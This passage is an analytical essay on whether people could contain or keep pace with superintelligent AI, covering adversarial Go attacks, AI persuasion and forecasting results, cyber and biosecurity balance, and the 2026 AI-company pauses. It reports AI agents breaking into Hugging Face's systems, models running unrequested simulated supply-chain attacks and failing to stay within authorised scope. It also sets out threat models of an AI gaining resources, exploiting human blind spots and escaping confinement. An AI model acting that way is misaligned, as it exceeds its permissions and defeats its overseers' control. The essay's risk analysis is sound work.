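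Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the queen-for-knight games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the program, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive fast games. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, had a losing score on his first day but eventually won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute its opponents have.

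Chess therefore supports a weaker claim than the second premise. A more skilled player can overcome a large material deficit, especially when the opponent has to hurry, but still loses if the deficit is big enough. Chess players also follow known rules. In a real conflict, the smarter side might find a kind of move its opponents had never imagined, while the side with more resources could bring in new forces partway through.

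### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A player that is much stronger on average can still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program was not good at Go in general. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late.

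The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo had enough computing power to examine up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, an amateur Go player, then learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this helped only partly. When researchers trained new versions of the attack, one beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games. Another beat the May 2024 version in 56%, even though KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. The original attack won more often against an undefended program, so the extra training made the weakness harder to exploit. People can easily handle the positions involved.

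KataGo's losses are good evidence against treating intelligence as a single quantity that makes its owner stronger everywhere. They are weaker evidence that people could defeat a superintelligence by exploiting its blind spots. The researchers could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't learn from its losses during those games. People might not have a fixed copy of a superintelligence to practise on, and a system that noticed the trick could change its behaviour. A superintelligence could also look for blind spots in people, much as Leela's odds network exploits the kinds of mistakes people make in complicated positions.

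### Human ability with tools and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to comparing a machine with an unaided human brain. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, not to become a separate species competing with humans. Like Henrich, they attribute what people can do today mainly to inherited tools and knowledge, not to better brains. They see AI as another such tool, so a fair comparison would be between an AI system and people who have AI of their own.

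A strong reply to the gorilla comparison is that people can use machines to defend themselves against other machines, whereas gorillas can't use human technology. The reply holds only if the machines on the human side are nearly as capable as the opponent, people can rely on them, and people can still direct them effectively when decisions have to be made faster than people can follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a testable prediction, which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes in full. They think human limits leave AI much room to do better at chess, but at relatively few practical tasks. At many others, they think people are already close to the best possible performance and chance causes most of the remaining errors. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated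 tools, at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. Participants were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

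The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinions on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
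| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

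The AI seems to have won mainly through quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

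In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage in speed than in quality. The distinction makes little difference to someone debating an AI system, since nobody will normally slow it down. But it matters for predicting how much further the advantage can grow, because people can only read so many claims in one conversation.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

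Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about persuasion and forecasting are already false or soon will be. The persuasion results refute the broad claim that AI can't meaningfully outperform trained people, at least in text conversations between strangers. But the original prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence to a charity hardly counts. The experiments also didn't test people with simple automated tools, because the human persuaders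 couldn't paste in prepared text. A team with a good library of arguments might have closed some of the gap.

### AI against expert forecasters

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants estimate the probabilities of events such as a state restricting data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Earlier that summer, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI victory at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

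The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and a single tournament involves a lot of luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such successes as more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems and found them almost level. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

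Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026, but it compared current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that those forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The company has an interest in the result, but its objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mention teams in their prediction.

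So the forecasting prediction still stood at the start of December 2026. AI had caught up with trained people but had not clearly passed them. The next year or two should be more informative. If rapid progress stopped just above the human level, that would suggest chance explains most of the remaining error.

A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film revenues by only 3–6%. Reeves takes this as a sign that there is little room for better forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep matches even, and that geopolitical events may be more predictable. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, his rough guesses imply that the best possible AI would have given it between 54% and 62%, on average.

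Even if Reeves is right, forecasting may be an exception. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that forecasting is close to its ceiling and that chess, mathematics and programming are better guides to what AI will do in most fields.

Tournament questions also leave out part of what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by steering. To choose a plan, a system has to predict the results of its possible actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on "if this happens, what follows?" questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may do better, but winning a forecasting tournament doesn't show that they can.

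### Repeated contests and access to the world

A small advantage can become decisive if a contest has many independent rounds. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets gains little from one bet, but has a better than 99.9% chance of being ahead after 10,000. One developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Luck may have helped, since many people try this and the winners attract attention. When Alexander asked, the developer said he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already made the easy money and rivals now had similar systems.

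A superintelligence might similarly gain resources quickly from a small start, until its opponents noticed and adapted. It would do best where it could make many attempts unobserved and learn from each one. It might get only one open attempt to seize power, with no chance to practise. The system could also lose its access to computers if that attempt failed, although people might not get a second chance either if it succeeded.

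Even a very persuasive AI system's influence depends on its access to people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms can verify users' identities, and that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. A system that could talk to millions of people every day would have far more influence than an equally persuasive one that could talk to only a few engineers.

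In the chess games, Leela started without a rook and never got it back. People, however, may give AI systems money, computing power and control of equipment long before any conflict, because the systems are useful. A system that already ran much of the economy would not have a large handicap to overcome, so even a modest advantage in intelligence might be enough to win.

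## Whether countermeasures can keep pace

People have the best chance of containing AI systems while they still control the money, computers and equipment. A countermeasure is any human response that prevents, reduces or repairs harm from AI, such as a security patch, a vaccine, a law or a pause in development. Even a good countermeasure can fail if it comes too late, so we can compare how quickly AI gains new abilities with how long people take to notice a danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

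### A six-month response

In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI software first doubles in quality in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They calculated that progress would reach ten times its present pace in 17 months. Suppose, for comparison, that a government needs six months to put a response in place.

If the government starts at month 0, the software improves about 2.6-fold (1.4 doublings) before the response is ready, compared with roughly 250-fold (about 8 doublings) if it starts at month 12.

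This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that AI has fully automated AI research by month 0, that chips and data never run short, and that the returns to research stay constant. A doubling means the same chips can do twice as much research, which doesn't make AI twice as dangerous. The figure of 8 is inflated because the response ends about three weeks before the formula reaches infinity. If no doubling can take less than a month, it drops to about 5.

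The table shows how many doublings happen during the six months under different assumptions.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Response begins at month 0 | Response begins at month 6 | Response begins at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (steady progress) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 91% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 82% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 76%, but never less than a month | 1.4 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
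| 76% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 8.0 |

The rates of 91%, 82% and 76% are all consistent with the same returns to research effort (r), so a government that knew r still could not tell whether waiting a year would leave it with a slightly harder problem or a hopeless one. The first column is nearly the same in every row, so the government would have little warning in the early months of which case applied.

Starting early helps whenever progress accelerates, but a government can start early only on dangers it has foreseen. A response may also be useless against systems built a year after it was designed.

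Even if AI progress never accelerates, people fall behind whenever it is faster than their response. Suppose AI creates one problem a month that needs a new law, and a legislature takes six months to pass each law and can work on three at a time. It passes six laws a year while twelve problems arise, so the backlog grows by six a year. More staff could clear the backlog, but every law would still arrive six months after the problem. How fast people can respond varies greatly from one field to another.

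### Computer security

AI can speed up both attackers and defenders of computer systems, since both work on code. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that METR's 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. A system that can work on code for longer can look for flaws for an attacker or for the software's owner.

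*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it is more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance than which side it favours now. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave part of an answer in 2019, finding that when both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but software that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, and a defender who searches hard enough may find them all.

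Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find the same share of them. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can use.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes everything it finds | Defender fixes only half in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better AI eventually helps the defender if the defender fixes every flaw, but it keeps helping the attacker if the defender fixes only half of them in time. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes, which people still mostly decide.

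Many organisations are slow to install security updates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks of release. In 2017, Microsoft released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack, which still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

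That March, the US Department of Homeland Security warned the credit reporting agency Equifax about a flaw in software it used. Staff patched most of the affected systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers broke in two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax did not notice the break-in for 76 days. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's software, but Equifax had not acted on this advice.

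AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a published flaw. Murphy and Stone report that one of them, working with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exploited several serious flaws of this kind within hours, using only the public descriptions and the code's change history. AI also makes attacks cheaper. Murphy and Stone argue that many poorly defended companies have escaped attack so far because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets, and they expect this protection to disappear.

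On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked for the attack, so the figures reflect how readily the models attack as well as how skilled they are at it.

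AI also helps defenders, who can use it to check new code before release, find forgotten machines like the one at Equifax and spot suspicious traffic. Murphy and Stone expect monitoring to eventually give defenders a decisive advantage, because defenders control their own networks. But every company has a different mix of old and new systems, and fitting the tools to them may take months or years. Writing patches faster would help much less, since Google's security team reports that suppliers already fix about 97% of the flaws it finds within its roughly 90-day deadline.

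*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also finds that AI has so far mainly helped defenders. Its outlook is more pessimistic, however, because it finds that the newest systems may help attackers more. One reason it gives is the growing cost of running the most capable models. A bank can probably afford to have such a model check its systems constantly, but a small hospital may not be able to.

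Large technology companies therefore have a reasonable chance of keeping pace, but many organisations that people rely on do not. Some could improve quickly by moving to services whose provider installs the patches. Others run equipment that an update might break, or depend on a supplier that has gone out of business. The harm also reaches people who had no say in decisions about security, such as patients at the British hospitals that WannaCry disrupted.

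### Engineered viruses

Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that people still have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. A virus spreads by itself once released. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week would reach about 100,000 cases in ten weeks and 100 million in twenty if nothing slowed it down. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or avoid one another, but a delay of a few weeks in vaccination can still lead to far more infections.

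Faster design would save little of this time. Once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can already design the code for an mRNA vaccine in hours, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026). During the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators first authorised such a vaccine about eleven months after the virus's sequence was published. Most of that time went on testing and preparing for production. AI might shorten these steps by choosing better candidates or improving factories, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether the vaccine protects people.

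Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, compared attack and defence in biology more broadly in 2025. Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises the five differences they found. Four of them favour the attacker:

- Pathogens spread faster than defenders can develop and distribute treatments.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles for whole populations cost billions.
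- An attacker can choose one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and any new variants.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure of defence could lead to a global catastrophe.

The fifth favours defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and open access to science. Turner warns that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to get.

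The list somewhat understates the attacker's difficulties. Before the release, an attacker also has to do slow physical work in secret, such as obtaining materials and growing the pathogen. A failed attempt may lead to an arrest. AI speeds up the planning more than the laboratory work, so defenders have time to intervene before the release.

This suggests two kinds of countermeasure that avoid the race between virus and vaccine. One is to stop attacks early, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. In Axios's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND researcher Guerra proposes limiting the most dangerous biological data to legitimate scientists while keeping the rest open. Such limits could slow useful research, and they can't recover data that people have already copied.

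The other is to install defences that work against many pathogens before anyone knows which one is coming. Equipment that disinfects indoor air doesn't need a new design for every virus. Installing it in enough buildings could take years, but a government can start now, when a six-month delay does much less harm than it would during an outbreak. Governments would have to pay for this protection without knowing whether they would ever need it.

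### Laws and institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could soon bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability has grown about 25-fold a year, because running each one takes about a tenth of the computing power it took the year before and the available hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year.

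If AI research effort comes to equal human research effort, and both keep growing at their current rates, the total will be about 13 times as large a year later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade would be likely even without a software feedback loop, and even if computing power stopped growing. Their forecast therefore doesn't depend on the premise about self-improvement that critics such as Thorstad find hardest to accept. But it assumes that more thinking substantially increases research output, which is much more plausible in mathematics than in medicine.

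To show what such a pace would mean for governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The atomic bomb is first used about three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the president and his advisers had had to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

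Faster technological change would be hard to keep up with because people would not think or talk any faster. If everything sped up equally, including people, nothing important would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of ordinary technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions can act much faster in an emergency than they usually do. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020, but officials already had a draft bill for a flu pandemic, and everyone could see the emergency. In an AI emergency, a government might have no draft bill ready, and a private company might hold most of the evidence of the danger.

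Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare plans in advance and activate them when evidence of particular risks appears. To obtain that evidence, they propose standard reports on how much of companies' AI research is automated and how quickly AI is improving. They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. Inspections could let regulators start responding before a public release, but would not shorten the time needed to act on the findings.

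They also worry that as AI takes over more research inside these companies, staff could lose both the opportunity and the skill to spot problems, and an unreliable system might pass its flaws on to its successors. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real harm, but people can't examine that many cases closely without help from AI.

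A rapid advance could also remove checks on power. Courts, voters and rival states can't restrain a government or company that thinks and acts far faster than they do. If one group gained a decisive lead before anyone had agreed on limits, a later law might be impossible to enforce against it.

New AI systems may appear much faster than they change daily life. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out that companies have to redesign their work and that people have to learn when to trust the systems. The delay gives legislators more time to deal with problems caused by widespread use, such as unemployment, but it helps little with a system that is dangerous while its developer is still testing it.

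### Leaving problems to later AI systems

If AI becomes very capable and does what people want, it might solve many of these problems better and faster than people can now. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. There is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much more easily, except to help patients in the meantime.

One objection is that some problems will arise before AI can solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A more capable system that came later could not easily undo this, because the same group would probably control that system too. Some human processes, such as elections, treaty negotiations and the training of officials, also take years however good the advice is.

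Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each thought they had an even chance of controlling all the benefits of superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed half to that gamble, since losing would be terrible and the second half of the wealth would add less than the first. Once one country had won, it would have little reason to share. The argument assumes that each side would trust the other to keep the agreement after winning, and that trust is the hardest part to arrange.

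Governments can also prepare early to use AI, for example by changing purchasing rules that would prevent officials from using the best systems in a crisis. This seems worth doing even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

### A four-month head start

AI companies can help defenders by giving them new models first. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the case for giving security professionals the best AI tools so that they can patch flaws and counter attacks. It links this to "defensive acceleration", an agenda associated with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

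Defenders' head start lasts until attackers can use an equally capable model. Companies can monitor the use of their own models, but anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 comparison by Edwards and Emberson that put the best open models four months behind the best closed ones.

Four months is plenty of time for an organisation that installs patches within two weeks. It would not have been enough for Equifax, which left a forgotten application exposed for nearly five months, or to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. Defenders may also have less than four months, because attackers could steal a closed model or trick it into helping them.

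An intelligence explosion might increase the defenders' lead in ability without giving them any more time. In the two-clock example, a system four months ahead of its rivals is about 0.9 doublings ahead at month 4. If the lag stays at four months, the leader is about 3.3 doublings ahead by month 16, or roughly tenfold. A defender with a tenfold advantage in software could find flaws that attackers would miss, but would still have only four months to get hospitals to install the fixes.

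A longer lag gives defenders more time, but it also gives whoever controls the best models more power over everyone else. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power. A company could reduce this tradeoff by giving many independent defenders early access, although each additional user makes a leak more likely.

Early access also works only if the defenders' AI is reliable, and people don't yet know how to use AI systems dependably to supervise other AI systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that biology favours attack over defence, though future technology might conceivably shift the balance towards defence. That is a reasonable hope for the long run, but an attacker only needs to act before the defensive technology is ready.

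### Vinge on prohibition and confinement

If people can't speed up their responses enough, they could slow AI development instead. Vinge doubted this would work. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

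Vinge was equally doubtful about the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to allow superhuman machines but keep them confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. For every day that passed outside, the prisoner would have more than 2,700 years to come up with "helpful advice" that would free them. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour machines with looser rules.

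A confined machine that thinks much faster than its human keepers would learn about them very slowly, since a few spoken words from them would seem to take weeks. Strictly limiting its output would also help, but would make it less useful. Confinement can fail long before machines are superhuman, however. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

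Vinge's argument about prohibition mainly concerns who would build the machines and doesn't address how much later they would be built. If a ban stopped the leading developer and the next one was two years behind, the ban would cause a delay of up to two years, enough for four of the six-month responses in the example. The delay would be wasted if nobody used it to prepare, and the new leader might be less careful than the old one.

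A developer that pauses alone can delay the most advanced AI only by the length of its lead. If its nearest rival is four months behind and doesn't slow down, the rival catches up after four months, and a longer pause adds no further delay. Leading companies are often closer together than that. A company that wants a longer delay has to persuade its rivals to slow down too.

### The pauses of 2026

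In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks. At one doubling every 4.5 months, two weeks is about a tenth of a doubling. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its higher-risk training.

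OpenAI paused again in September, after discovering more unauthorised behaviour by its agents. The Associated Press reported that the pause covered training of its latest models and would end only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

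No law required these pauses, so they can't show what a prohibition would do. They do provide some evidence about the competitive pressure Vinge described, and much of it supports him. While OpenAI was holding back, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. METR's study, which used models that finished training as late as October, still found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before.

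But competition didn't prevent all restraint. OpenAI gave up a planned release in an extremely competitive market, though it may also have feared another public failure. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

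The two companies agreed only to the first step, having evaluators inside the company, which neither had to worry about taking alone. Evaluators don't slow a company down unless someone acts on their findings. Slowing down would require the second step, and a company that expects its rivals to cheat has the same reason to continue that Vinge gave in 1993.

### Agreements between governments

Governments could remove some of this pressure by applying the same rules to every company. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord may improve the companies' safety procedures, but it doesn't limit how quickly they develop AI.

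A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents with China, along with regular talks on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither country agreed to slow down AI development, but an incident channel can help both start responding to incidents sooner, and it might prevent one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack.

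Chan and colleagues suggest a stronger measure, a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. If each doubling had to take at least three months, capabilities would double at most twice during a six-month response, however late it began. But it is hard to decide what counts as a doubling. METR's estimates of how much progress had sped up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so a company accused of breaking the limit could probably find a credible analysis to support its case.

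Enforcing a speed limit would also give a government a good deal of power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. A country might attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead, so an international agreement might reduce the risk of war even if it slowed AI only a little.

An international limit would need a way to catch cheating. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and the treaty had no inspectors to discover it. Training the most advanced AI should be harder to hide, because it takes very large data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of these centres and more research on verifying agreements.

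Better software would gradually weaken controls that rely on counting chips. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years. In a software intelligence explosion, the number would fall much faster. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually they would be watching so many small data centres that the limit would become very hard to enforce.
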